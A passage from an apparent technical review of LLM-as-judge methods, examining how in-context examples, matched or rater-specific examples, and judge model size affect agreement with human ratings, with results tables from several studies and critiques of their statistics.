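| GPT-4 | Three | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | Three | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |
| Claude-v1 | None | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | Three | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% |

(The rows for GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 don't all add up to 100% because some verdicts were unreadable.)

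All three judges became more consistent, and their strong preference for the first answer shrank or disappeared. But GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human votes on MT-Bench about as often with examples as without. Zheng and colleagues used the prompt without examples in the rest of their work.

One likely reason better consistency didn't raise agreement is that the consistency test used nearly equal answers, where the order of the answers matters most, while MT-Bench's human votes cover many pairs with a clear winner. GPT-4 was already consistent on 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, so in-context examples could barely improve consistency there.

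The verdicts in the examples came from GPT-4, not from people. Zheng and colleagues chose examples they considered good, which adds a little human judgement, but the examples mostly showed GPT-4 its own way of judging. The trial therefore can't show whether GPT-4 would have learned from human verdicts.

The tie example may also explain part of the gain in consistency. A judge that calls two similar answers a tie in both orders counts as consistent. If the example made judges more likely to declare ties, consistency would rise even if they were no better at telling the answers apart.

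### One example for every rating

*Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that used human labels. It tested Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B on 29 grading tasks, with material that included news summaries, translations, chains of reasoning and answers to medical questions. For each possible label, the prompt included one example on which the human raters had agreed.

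On average, the examples made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.1 for Mixtral, and fell by 1.4 for Llama. But there were large changes on individual tasks, some of which the table shows.

| Task | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency of summaries | 4.5% → 35.6% | 3.3% → 8.9% | 2.6% → 4.6% |
| Factual consistency of summaries | 83.6% → 75.0% | 68.8% → 12.0% | 68.8% → 36.6% |
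| Relevance of summaries | 37.3% → 25.6% | 31.3% → 1.9% | 41.3% → 37.8% |
| Coherence of reasoning (e-SNLI) | 84.7% → 83.7% | 39.4% → 86.3% | 73.6% → 77.8% |
| Choosing between two answers (LLMBar) | 85.1% → 84.7% | 77.2% → 71.8% | 86.5% → 81.1% |

Claude 3 Sonnet's average gain comes entirely from one task, judging the fluency of summaries. Without that task, its average would have fallen by 0.3 points. It improved on 15 tasks, got worse on 13 and stayed the same on one, which is about what one would expect if the examples had no consistent effect.

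On fluency, the examples seem to have helped by teaching the judge how to use the rating scale. An accuracy of 4.5% is far below what random guessing would give on a scale with only a few ratings, so the judge must have been using the ratings differently from the people. A simple correction applied to its scores after judging raised accuracy to about 80%, more than twice what the examples achieved. The other two judges had the same mismatch, but examples barely helped them.

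Examples may also have distorted how the judges used the rating scale on factual consistency, where all three got worse. If people gave most summaries the top rating, a prompt with one example of each rating would make low ratings look far more common than they were, and the judges may then have given them too often. That would also fit Mixtral's very large drop. Van den Burg and colleagues suggest another cause for poor results, which is that the longer prompts became too complicated for the models to follow.

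Accuracy here means an exact match with the human rating, so it doesn't show whether a judge shifted all its scores or ranked the summaries differently. Comparing two answers avoids that problem because it has no scale, and it is the closest of these tasks to pairwise judging of long answers. None of the three judges improved at this task, and Mixtral and Llama each lost more than five points.

### A wider range of scores

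The most favourable results come from answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gave three open models up to three human-rated examples in the same language and for the same rubric as the answer being judged. The examples covered different ratings where possible. The judges rated clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness from 0 to 2.

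| Judge | Correlation with people, no examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M 24B | 0.106 | 0.184 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.124 | 0.166 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.011 | 0.019 |

With three examples, a 24-billion-parameter model had a higher correlation with human scores than GPT-5.5 had without any (0.123). The study didn't test GPT-5.5 with examples, and even a correlation of 0.184 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in human scores. Each correlation has a margin of error of at least 0.05, so the gain for Gemma is less certain than the gain for Sarvam-M.

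The number of examples seems to matter. One version of Sarvam-M, trained on prompts with one example each, had a correlation of 0.106 when the judging prompt also had one example and 0.177 when it had three. Another trained version reached 0.178 with two examples and only 0.184 with three.

Part of the improvement came from wider use of the scale. On average, the spread of the three judges' scores rose from 32% of the spread of human scores without examples to 62% with them. The scale has only three levels, so if a judge gives nearly every answer a 2, its scores don't show any differences it could detect between them. Using 0 and 1 as well makes those differences visible, which can raise the judge's correlation with human scores even if its criteria haven't changed. Stretching all its scores by the same factor would not affect the correlation.

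The paper tries to separate these effects by dividing the change in each judge's scores into three parts: an exaggeration of the judge's original scores, a movement towards human scores, and everything else. On average, the movement towards human scores made up 1.1% of the change caused by examples. The paper therefore concludes that such interventions mostly spread scores out without moving them towards human scores.

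The 1.1% figure understates the movement because it is calculated from squared lengths. Measured by length, about a tenth of the change was towards human scores, which is small but could still matter for a judge whose correlation started at 0.1. The paper's other measure, an angle based on the worst-matched part of the scores, stayed near 88°, but its error range is too wide to rule out a modest improvement.

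Agreement on completeness stayed about the same when examples were added, and the improvement came from the other rubrics. Three short examples may not show a judge how to notice what a long answer leaves out.

### Testing whether the verdicts matter

None of these three experiments fully separates learning the criterion from learning the format or scale. A direct test would compare three prompts: one without examples, one with examples and their real human verdicts, and one with the same examples but shuffled verdicts. Shuffling keeps the format, the texts and the number of A, B and tie labels the same. If agreement rose equally with real and shuffled verdicts, the judge wouldn't have learned the raters' preferences from the examples.

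Such a test needs many human labels, because the effect is likely to be small. Suppose real verdicts improve agreement by 3 percentage points over shuffled ones, and the judge is right under only one of the two prompts on 20% of pairs. A study would need about 1,700 labelled pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 95% confidence level. A developer who tries examples on 100 pairs and sees agreement rise from 65% to 68% has little evidence that the examples helped.

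### The mix and order of the verdicts

Even correct human verdicts can mislead a judge if the prompt contains an unusual mix of them. Suppose people prefer A and B equally often and never declare a tie. Four random examples will include two of each only 37.5% of the time, and all four will have the same letter 12.5% of the time. A judge that copies the frequencies in its prompt will lean towards one position whenever the mix is uneven.

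Ties are harder to represent. In SciArena, about 11% of votes were for a tie or for both answers being bad. Four examples drawn at random from all the votes would include none of these about 62% of the time, which might make a judge declare ties even less often. MT-Bench's fixed set overrepresented ties, since one of its three examples was a tie. Deliberately including too many ties could help a judge that almost never declares them, but the developer would need to check that it didn't start declaring them too often.

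The order of the examples could also matter, and a trial with only one set of examples can't separate the effect of order from the effect of content. In the MT-Bench trial, GPT-3.5 favored the first answer in 40 cases and the second in one without examples, but the first in 13 and the second in 23 with them. The original bias toward the first answer clearly disappeared, but the 23–13 split could easily be chance. Even if the new bias is real, it could come from the order of the three examples, something in their answers, or their verdicts.

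A fixed set of in-context examples biases every verdict in the same direction, which can change which system ranks first. If the longer answer wins in all the examples, every system that writes long answers may benefit. Drawing new examples at random for each prompt turns much of this bias into noise, which averages out over many comparisons but makes individual verdicts harder to reproduce.

Showing the judge both orders of the answers reduces a bias towards A or B, but it can't correct a preference for longer answers, because swapping the answers doesn't change their length. A developer using fixed examples can guard against this preference by including cases where a short answer won, and by repeating part of the evaluation with a different set of examples.

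### Examples that leave out the reasoning

Many human preference datasets record only which answer won, so examples made from them show a verdict with no explanation. A judge given such examples might imitate them and reason less before deciding. The best evidence for this concern comes from medical question answering, not from judging answers.

In *MedUPS*, Ben Shoham, Perets and colleagues (2026) gave models the first part of a real case report and asked for the next clinical step, such as which test to order. An LLM judge checked their answers against the rest of the report at 500 decision points. Some prompts included five examples with the correct answer but no reasoning.

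| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 60.9% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 luna | 59.8% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 55.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 42.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-3-8B | 37.8% | 39.8% |
| MedReason-8B | 35.9% | 32.1% |

Examples lowered accuracy by roughly 4 to 6 points for four of the five open models. The two GPT-5.6 models lost less than a point each, which could be chance. HuatuoGPT-3-8B gained two points. Ben Shoham and colleagues say it benefited from seeing the format because it was the weakest at following instructions.

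They think the other open models did worse because the examples encouraged short answers with too little reasoning. That is plausible, but they didn't test examples that included reasoning, so the longer prompt or the choice of cases could also be responsible. Also, the models were predicting what happened next in a case, which is quite different from comparing two finished answers.

Fan and colleagues give a rough idea of what a judge of long answers could lose. They told five judges to give a verdict without writing out their reasoning. The prompts included a reference answer but no graded examples.

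| Judge | Change in accuracy, English | Change in accuracy, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | −6.2 | −3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −6.0 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −4.8 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | −0.8 | +0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −0.3 | −1.7 |

The average loss was 3.6 points on the English comparisons but only 0.4 on the Chinese ones, where the smaller sample makes the individual changes less certain. If verdict-only examples had the same effect as this instruction, they could easily cancel a small gain from learning the raters' criterion. The losses also vary widely between judges, so developers would need to test the model they plan to use.

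Part of the English loss may come from a change in how the judge used ties. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell by 6 points, but its macro-F1, which gives ties the same weight as the other outcomes, rose by 2.9. That could happen if the judge declared more ties when it gave no explanation, with some of them correct and others replacing correct choices of A or B.

Including a written reason in each example should reduce the risk of shorter reasoning and can make the criterion clearer. The reason should come from the person who gave the verdict, because a model writing it afterwards may give a convincing explanation that has little to do with why the person chose that answer.

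### When the examples are long

Examples with long answers make the prompt much longer, but their labels are no more informative. The table compares prompts with four pairwise examples, using the average answer lengths that Chen and colleagues measured. It leaves out questions, instructions and reasons.

| Material | Tokens per answer | The pair to judge | Four examples | Example tokens per bit, at best |
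|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 194 | 388 | about 1,550 | about 730 |
| LongJudgeBench, average | 9,250 | 18,500 | 74,000 | about 35,000 |
| LongJudgeBench, scientific surveys | about 29,000 | 58,000 | 232,000 | about 109,000 |

Four examples make the prompt about five times as long in every row. Judging an average LongJudgeBench pair in both orders takes about 37,000 tokens without examples and 185,000 with them. Fixed examples can be cheaper than random ones because some providers charge less when many prompts begin with the same text.

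Models can also have trouble using such long examples. *AcademicEval* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing missing parts of research papers, such as the title or the introduction. Adding two complete papers as examples increased the prompt for the title task from about 10,000 tokens to 30,000. Quality commonly fell as prompts grew, although examples from papers by collaborators of a paper's authors sometimes gave modest gains. Judging a report is a different task, but a judge also has to find the relevant part of a very long prompt.

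A developer can save space by choosing short examples. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* took the shortest ones first and cut the number from three to two or one when the prompt would otherwise have been too long. Short examples can teach a judge the format and scale, but not how people react when a 12,000-token report contradicts itself or spends most of its length on the wrong question.

Pointwise examples need only one answer each, which would cut the 74,000 tokens to 37,000. Excerpts would save much more, since several would fit in the space of one full report. Each could include the question, a paragraph with an unsupported claim, and a person's explanation of why the claim lowered the score. An excerpt would leave out some of the evidence behind the person's verdict, but it would still show which fault mattered.

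## When examples are chosen to match the case or the rater

A judge may learn more from examples that resemble the case it is judging, or that come from the rater whose verdict it is predicting. In several experiments, matched examples helped more than random ones, but the largest gains were in ranking whole systems and imitating a single rater rather than in agreeing with people more often on individual long answers.

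### How LitJudge builds its prompt

Without examples, the judge in LitReview Arena ranked human-written reviews far too low. To bring it closer to the experts, Zhao and colleagues built LitJudge. It uses the same model, Qwen3-235B, but assembles a new set of examples for every pair of drafts:

1. A program reduces the drafts to their headings and lead sentences and maps how the paragraphs relate to one another. It then retrieves up to three expert-graded pairs with the most similar maps. These serve the question about structure.
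2. It retrieves up to three graded pairs on the closest topics, by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). These serve the questions about coverage of the literature and support for claims.
3. It adds three research gaps taken from expert-written reviews, to show what a good suggestion for further research looks like. The selection rule favors relevant gaps but penalizes any that resemble one already chosen, so the judge doesn't see the same fashionable idea three times.

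No group of examples is specific to overall usefulness. Each graded pair shows the experts' verdicts on all five questions, so a pair chosen for its structure also gives the judge information about coverage. Everything goes into one prompt, which can contain fourteen drafts, twelve in the examples and two to compare. LitJudge's prompt leaves out the reasons the experts wrote for their verdicts.

### Random examples produced half of the gain

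Zhao and colleagues also tested the same number of randomly drawn examples. The table shows how closely the judge's ranking of systems correlated with the experts'.

| Question | No examples | Random examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 0.552 | 0.484 | 0.576 |
| Support for claims | 0.442 | 0.554 | 0.673 |
| Structure | 0.467 | 0.583 | 0.649 |
| Research suggestions | 0.430 | 0.737 | 0.842 |
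| Overall usefulness | 0.467 | 0.634 | 0.792 |

Random examples helped on four of the five questions. They produced about half of LitJudge's gain on overall usefulness and about three quarters of its gain on research suggestions. Matched examples did better than random ones on every question. On coverage, random examples made the judge worse than it was with no examples, while matched examples made it very slightly better. LitJudge also improved on the no-example judge with three other base models, but random examples were tested only with Qwen3-235B.

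Unmatched examples had much less effect in the experiments on MT-Bench and on short grading tasks. They may have helped here because the judge had one large error that was easy to correct. Human drafts appear in about 30% of LitReview Arena's matches and usually win, so six random pairs would include at least one human draft about 88% of the time. The judge could have learned from these pairs that experts like that kind of writing. However, the judge also ranked human drafts too low on coverage, and random examples made its coverage ranking worse. Publishing the rank of human drafts under each prompt would show whether this explanation is right.

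### What a ranking of ten systems can show

The paper's main text calls LitJudge's figures "agreement accuracy", while the appendix calls them Spearman correlations. The appendix must be right, because another table lists 0.467 as the no-example judge's correlation on overall usefulness and gives its accuracy separately, as 60.6%. LitJudge's correlation can't be compared with the consistency between experts, because the experts' figure, 86.1%, is a share of individual pairs. The paper describes the two as comparable, but it doesn't report LitJudge's accuracy on individual pairs.

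A correlation across ten systems can change a lot when only one system moves. In the published rankings for overall usefulness, moving human drafts from eighth place to sixth would raise the correlation from 0.64 to 0.78, and moving them to first would raise it to 0.98, even if the nine AI systems stayed in the judge's original order. LitJudge's gain could therefore come mostly from judging human drafts better, with little change in how it compares AI-written reviews with each other.

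The correlations are also imprecise. If the ten systems are a sample of all the systems someone might want to rank, the 95% range is roughly 0.3 to 0.95 for LitJudge's 0.792 and −0.2 to 0.85 for the no-example judge's 0.467. Both judges ranked the same systems, so the difference between their correlations is less uncertain than those ranges suggest. That difference consistently favors LitJudge across questions and base models, which is better evidence that LitJudge helps than any single figure. The difference between random and matched examples is less certain because it comes from one model.

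### Whether the examples gave away the answers

LitJudge drew on 500 graded pairs for what the paper calls "calibration and evaluation". The paper doesn't explain whether the program excluded the pair under test, or other pairs on the same topic, from the examples. Several experts judged some of the pairs, so a search for the closest topic could return the same two drafts with another expert's verdict. Random selection would rarely return those drafts, so any such overlap would exaggerate the benefit of matching.

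The research gaps carry a similar risk. They all come from human drafts, and the program gives priority to relevant ones. If one of the drafts being compared is human-written, the most relevant gaps could come from that draft, and the judge would then see the draft's own ideas presented as examples of good suggestions.

Zhao and colleagues tested LitJudge on a held-out 20% of AI subfields and report that its advantage carried over. In a pilot with biology reviews, LitJudge raised the correlation on overall usefulness from 0.59 to 0.88, though across only nine systems. Neither test included random examples, so the results support LitJudge as a whole more than matching examples in particular.

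It is also unclear how much the research gaps and the graded pairs each contribute to the gain, because no version of LitJudge leaves out just one of them. If the random control contained only graded pairs, as its description suggests, most of the improvement on research suggestions didn't require the gaps. They could account for at most the final increase, from 0.737 to 0.842, and better-matched pairs may have contributed to that too.

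### The same question and the same rater

An older experiment on translation separates the effect of matching examples to the case from that of matching them to the rater. In *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to mark the errors in machine translations. The examples were translations of the same text by systems other than the one under test, with errors marked by a person.

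The score below is F1, from 0 to 100, averaged over English–German and Chinese–English. It measures how well the judge found the characters that the human rater had marked as errors.

| Examples | F1 |
|---|---|
| Same text, same rater | 51.6 |
| Same text, different rater | 34.8 |
| Shuffled examples from the whole test | 34.7 |
| Different text, same rater | 27.1 |

Examples that matched only the text or only the rater did no better than shuffled examples. Those from the same rater but a different text did worse than shuffled ones, possibly because the shuffled examples sometimes included the right text by chance.

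Different systems often make the same mistake on the same sentence, so the judge could have been copying the errors marked in its examples. To test this, Finkelstein and colleagues wrote a program that marked an error wherever a phrase marked in the examples reappeared. The program scored about 32, so copying can't explain the whole result. The judge also found errors that were not in the examples and left some of the previously marked phrases unmarked, often correctly.

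With matched examples, the judge agreed with a rater more closely than another human rater did. The F1 between two people was only about 37 to 39. The judge had partly learned one rater's habits on one text, so its higher agreement doesn't make it a better evaluator than a person. When the examples came from a different rater, the judge agreed with the target rater about as well as people agreed with each other.

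A similar approach could work for long-form benchmarks, because developers often test new systems on the same questions. When a judge scores a new answer, its examples could be past human verdicts on other systems' answers to the same question. The benefit may be smaller than in translation, since two good reports on one question can differ far more than two translations of one sentence.

### Similar essays don't clearly beat a fixed set

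School essays are closer to long-form answers. Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026), in *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.3 70B grade 101 school-leaving exams, each already graded by one person, on a scale from 1 to 5. The weighted kappa between the model's and the human's final grades was 0.29 without examples, 0.48 with the single most similar graded text as an example, 0.47 with four and 0.38 with seven. A fixed set of the best, the worst and an average text gave a kappa of 0.46, so choosing examples by similarity made almost no difference.

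Kubesch and colleagues ran most set-ups only once, and they doubt the 0.48 because the same set-up did poorly on several of the separate criteria. They also tried having the model grade each example and then see the human grade before moving to the next. Similar texts worked badly in this format because very good or very bad ones pulled the next grade towards their own, and the fixed set was more stable.

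Results from classifying short texts are mixed too. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Stance Detection on Financial Targets* (2025) found that similar examples beat random ones by about two percentage points on average. In *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), which tested opinion detection in sentences, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 0.76 with random examples and 0.70 with similar ones. Similarity in wording or topic is useful only if people judged the two cases on similar grounds, and two essays on the same subject may have failed for different reasons.

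### Imitating one rater

Examples can also come from the person whose verdict the judge has to predict. *Learning Personalized Alignment for Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) described an early judge of this kind, which scored story plots differently for different reviewers. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach much more systematically with 32 professional annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness and could choose either reply or "neutral". For each task, 21 annotators made 100 judgements each, of which 40 formed a pool of examples and the other 60 were the test.

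The examples came in four types:

- the verdict alone
- the verdict with a log of the annotator's screen activity, such as clicks, scrolling and pauses
- the verdict with the annotator's explanation, recorded while watching a replay of the session
- all three together

The researchers combined these four types with four numbers of examples (one, two, four or eight) and four models from 2024 and 2025, for a total of 64 conditions. A program drew the examples at random from the rater's own pool, so they matched the rater but not the case. The judge first decided whether the rater would have a preference, and then which reply they would prefer.

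| Condition | Agreement, harmlessness | Agreement, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Verdicts only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Verdicts and screen activity | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Verdicts and explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| One example | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| Two examples | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Four examples | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| Eight examples | 50.3% | 51.9% |

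(The rows for types average over models and numbers of examples, and the rows for numbers average over models and types.)

He and colleagues conclude that the type of example mattered most, and its effect was the most consistent in their statistical tests. But on harmlessness, the gap between one example and eight (5.9 points) was larger than the gap between the best and worst types (4.8). Eight examples were no better than four, but one was significantly worse than either on both tasks, and slightly worse than none.

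Using one example probably worked badly because it shows only one outcome. With two or more, the program could balance neutral verdicts against preferences. This balance mattered because judges without examples almost never answered "neutral". On harmlessness, they gave that answer in at most 2.3% of cases, compared with 44% for people. Adding examples raised the judges' rate to 10–20%, depending on the model.

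Explanations were the most useful addition. They beat verdicts alone by 3.5 points on helpfulness and 1.6 points on harmlessness, though the harmlessness difference was not statistically significant. Annotators took just under a minute to make a judgement and about five more minutes to explain it. Logging their screen activity took no extra time but lowered agreement.

### How personal the gains are

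An annotator's own examples could improve predictions only because any examples would. To test this, He and colleagues also made predictions with other annotators' examples and scored them against the target annotator's verdicts. The target annotator's own examples did better by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. On harmlessness, this advantage rose from zero with one example to about four points with more. On helpfulness, it was already four points with one example and barely changed, so the paper's description of the advantage as absent with one example and growing with more is true only for harmlessness.

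Even so, the judges learned little about each person. Always guessing an annotator's most frequent label would score about 50% on harmlessness and 47% on helpfulness, and the average results with examples (48% and 51%) were not significantly better. This may be partly because the examples were balanced, so the judges couldn't see how often each person answers "neutral". The experiment didn't test a prompt that gives the judge that figure directly.

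He and colleagues also looked at cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority. The judges predicted the annotator's label in about 37% of these cases on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. Guessing at random among three labels would score 33%, and always choosing the majority label would score zero.

The best results were considerably higher than the averages. With eight examples that included explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 58.1% on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness, gains of 9.9 and 5.8 points over the same model without examples. But this condition was a favorable pick from 64. After correction for the number of comparisons, three of the 64 gains were significant on harmlessness and none on helpfulness.

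### Choosing among one person's verdicts

Once the examples come from the right rater, their similarity to the case seems to matter little. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, predicted individual annotators' labels on four tasks with short texts, such as detecting sarcasm and irony. Each prompt had ten of the annotator's past labels, chosen either for similarity to the new text or to reflect how often the annotator used each label. With GPT-4o, the two methods' average errors differed by at most 0.01 on every task, where the maximum error is 1. The models' predictions also reflected personal habits. One annotator gave the middle score on a scale from −5 to +5 much more often than colleagues did, and the models tended to do the same when predicting that person's scores.

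Another approach is to keep the examples that best predict the person's choices. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) had a model explain and predict a user's past choices and kept the cases it got right. They tried ten sets of these cases and used the one that best predicted the user's other choices. With Llama 3.3 70B, this raised agreement from 56.7% to 62.0% for Chatbot Arena users, and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. The Chatbot Arena gain is uncertain because each figure has a margin of error of about four points. A 3-billion-parameter model did not improve. Agreement was low throughout partly because the researchers kept only response pairs on which five LLM judges had disagreed.

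Space is a bigger obstacle for long answers. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a system that fits 16 to 35 of a person's past ratings into 3,000 tokens, about a sixth the length of an average LongJudgeBench pair. A short written profile of the rater would fit easily but may not be an adequate substitute. In the experiment by Ryan and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B matched Chatbot Arena users 53.7% of the time with a profile alone, no better than with no information about the user. On PRISM, giving the model users' demographic details didn't help either.

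## What larger, newer and longer-reasoning judges change

Replacing the judge with a more capable model usually raises agreement with people, and by a lot if the first judge was weak. Among competent models, most differences in agreement on long answers are only a few points, and the smaller or older model sometimes does better.

### Size within one family

Models of different sizes from one family share most of their training methods, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of size. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) gave the same prompt to six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They compared the models' verdicts with human votes on 6,500 pairs of chatbot replies. They also had each model rank 26 chatbots and correlated its ranking with one based on human votes.

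| Parameters | Agreement with human votes | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 36% | 0.09 |
| 1.5 billion | 37% | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 42% | 0.82 |
| 7 billion | 45% | 0.83 |
| 32 billion | 48% | 0.90 |
| 72 billion | 50% | 0.88 |

The percentages are low partly because people could also vote for a tie, so guessing would match only about a third of the votes. Agreement rose at every step. From 7 billion parameters upwards, each doubling in size added roughly 1.5 percentage points. With this prompt, judges below 7 billion parameters did no better than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

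A judge's size mattered less for ranking chatbots than for matching individual votes. The 3-billion-parameter judge matched only 42% of votes, but its ranking was close to the human one because many of its errors cancelled out. The 72-billion-parameter judge's ranking correlated slightly less with the human ranking than the 32-billion-parameter judge's did, but the difference is within the margin of error. A developer who only wants to know which chatbot is best may gain little from using the largest judge, unless the smaller one is biased toward some of the chatbots.

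### A newer small model can match an older large one

*REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models as judges with one simple prompt and averaged each model's accuracy over both orders of the answers. The answers are short, averaging at most 192 words in any of the four datasets, but the models include several generations and sizes of Meta's Llama. The table shows three of the datasets. One has pairs designed to mislead the judge about which answer follows the instruction, another has summaries written to a specific request, and the third is a sample of 200 pairs from MT-Bench.

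| Judge | Misleading pairs | Summaries | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.5% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | 66.9% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.7% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3% | 79.4% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.1% | 79.6% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 84.5% | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| o1-mini | 88.6% | 81.3% | 79.0% |
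| Agreement between people | 95% | 100% | 81% |

Llama 3.1 8B has about a ninth as many parameters as Llama 2 70B, but it did as well on summaries and MT-Bench and much better on the misleading pairs. Better training evidently made up for its smaller size.

Among Llama 3.1 judges, increasing the model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised agreement with human preferences by 10 to 28 points. Going from 70 to 405 billion added almost nothing on summaries and MT-Bench. On MT-Bench, disagreement between people could explain the plateau. People agreed with one another 81% of the time, so the highest possible score for a judge is between 81% and 89%. The best judges already score about 82%.

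Human disagreement is a much less likely explanation for the plateau on summaries, because Liu and colleagues kept only the pairs on which all annotators agreed. The five strongest judges in the table still scored between 79% and 81%. The same pairs may have been hard for all five, or their criteria for a good summary may have differed from the annotators'.

On misleading pairs, the larger Llama 2 models did worse than the smallest. The 7-billion-parameter model was guessing, while the 13-billion one scored 36.4% and the 70-billion one scored 32.4%. The two larger models had learned enough to prefer one answer consistently, but usually the wrong one. The next generation's 70-billion-parameter model did not have this problem, but its 8-billion one still did, scoring 43.6%.

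### Small differences on scientific answers

SciArena-Eval has much longer answers, and its 2,000 pairs allow several comparisons between related models. The table uses the scores Zhao and colleagues published for judges from 2025.

| Change | Agreement with researchers | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Larger: GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-4.1 | 60.5% → 61.9% | +1.4 |
| Larger: Llama 4 Scout to Maverick | 57.7% → 57.5% | −0.2 |
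| Larger: o4-mini to o3 | 64.8% → 65.1% | +0.3 |
| Larger: Gemini 2.5 Flash to Pro | 57.8% → 60.3% | +2.5 |
| Newer: o3 to GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 65.1% → 63.2% | −1.9 |
| More reasoning: GPT-5, medium to high | 60.6% → 63.2% | +2.6 |
| Reasoning model: DeepSeek-V3 to R1 | 60.5% → 61.2% | +0.7 |
| Reasoning model: GPT-4.1 to o4-mini | 61.9% → 64.8% | +2.9 |

The margin of error for a difference between two judges depends on how often only one of them is right, because pairs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison:

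$$\text{margin} \approx 1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of pairs and *d* is the share on which exactly one judge matches the human vote. The benchmark's published results don't include *d*. If *d* is between 0.20 and 0.35, the margin is 2.0 to 2.6 points. Only the gains for Gemini, for GPT-5 with more reasoning and for o4-mini over GPT-4.1 are large enough that they are probably real, and with eight comparisons, one of those could still be due to chance.

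More capable models tend to be better judges on this test. SciArena also ranks models by how often researchers prefer their answers. For the 13 models that appear in both lists, the correlation between that ranking and the ranking by judging accuracy is about 0.95. But models that write much better answers are only slightly better judges. The published ratings imply that researchers would prefer o3's answers to Llama 4 Maverick's about 85% of the time, yet as a judge, o3 agreed with researchers only 7.6 percentage points more often than Maverick did.

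No judge in the test could see the passages that the answers cite, which may have made the differences between the judges smaller.

### When the smaller or older judge wins

In LFQA-E, Fan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct beat the 72-billion-parameter version by 63.5% to 61.2% on the English comparisons and by 56.7% to 53.0% on the Chinese ones. The margin of error on the 2.3-point English lead is about 1.3 points if the two judges differ on a quarter of the 6,130 comparisons, but it should be somewhat wider because each question supplies several comparisons. The 32-billion model also recognized more ties, which accounts for about half a point of its lead.

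Salinas and colleagues tested the same two sizes of Qwen2.5 and found the larger one two points ahead. LFQA-E gives the judge a reference answer, so much of the judge's task is to check which answer covers more of the reference's points. A 32-billion-parameter model may be large enough for that. The prompts and the type of question also differed, so the reason for the reversal is uncertain. A developer can't assume that the better of two judges on one test will also be better on another.

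GPT-5 scored five points higher than GPT-4o on LFQA-E but about one point lower on the expert comparisons from 2023. The 2023 set has only 260 examples, so the true difference there could plausibly be anywhere from a modest loss to a gain of about five points.

The choice of model also had little effect when He and colleagues used four models to imitate individual annotators. Averaged over all types and numbers of examples, the models were within 1.4 points of one another on helpfulness. On harmlessness, the only significant difference was between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 50.2%, and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 46.4%. Without examples, the two scored about the same, at 48.2% and 48.0%, so the older model seems to have made better use of the annotators' examples, at least for this task.

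### Why GPT-5.2 did badly on long documents

On LongJudgeBench, GPT-5.2 averaged 48.2% accuracy over the four kinds of prompt, while Qwen3-32B, a much older and smaller open model, averaged 57.6% with its thinking mode off. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that general ability may not carry over to judging long documents. The table gives each judge's accuracy on each kind of material, averaged over the prompts.

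| Material | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, thinking | Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports (DeepResearch Bench) | 63.3% | 62.4% | 66.1% | 61.2% |
| Reports (RealDeepResearch) | 38.0% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 43.5% |
| Scientific surveys, structure | 59.9% | 44.7% | 70.6% | 39.9% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 65.1% | 47.7% | 71.2% | 24.1% |
| Creative writing | 61.1% | 63.8% | 58.7% | 54.9% |
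| Correctness of final answers | 63.5% | 58.9% | 68.0% | 75.9% |
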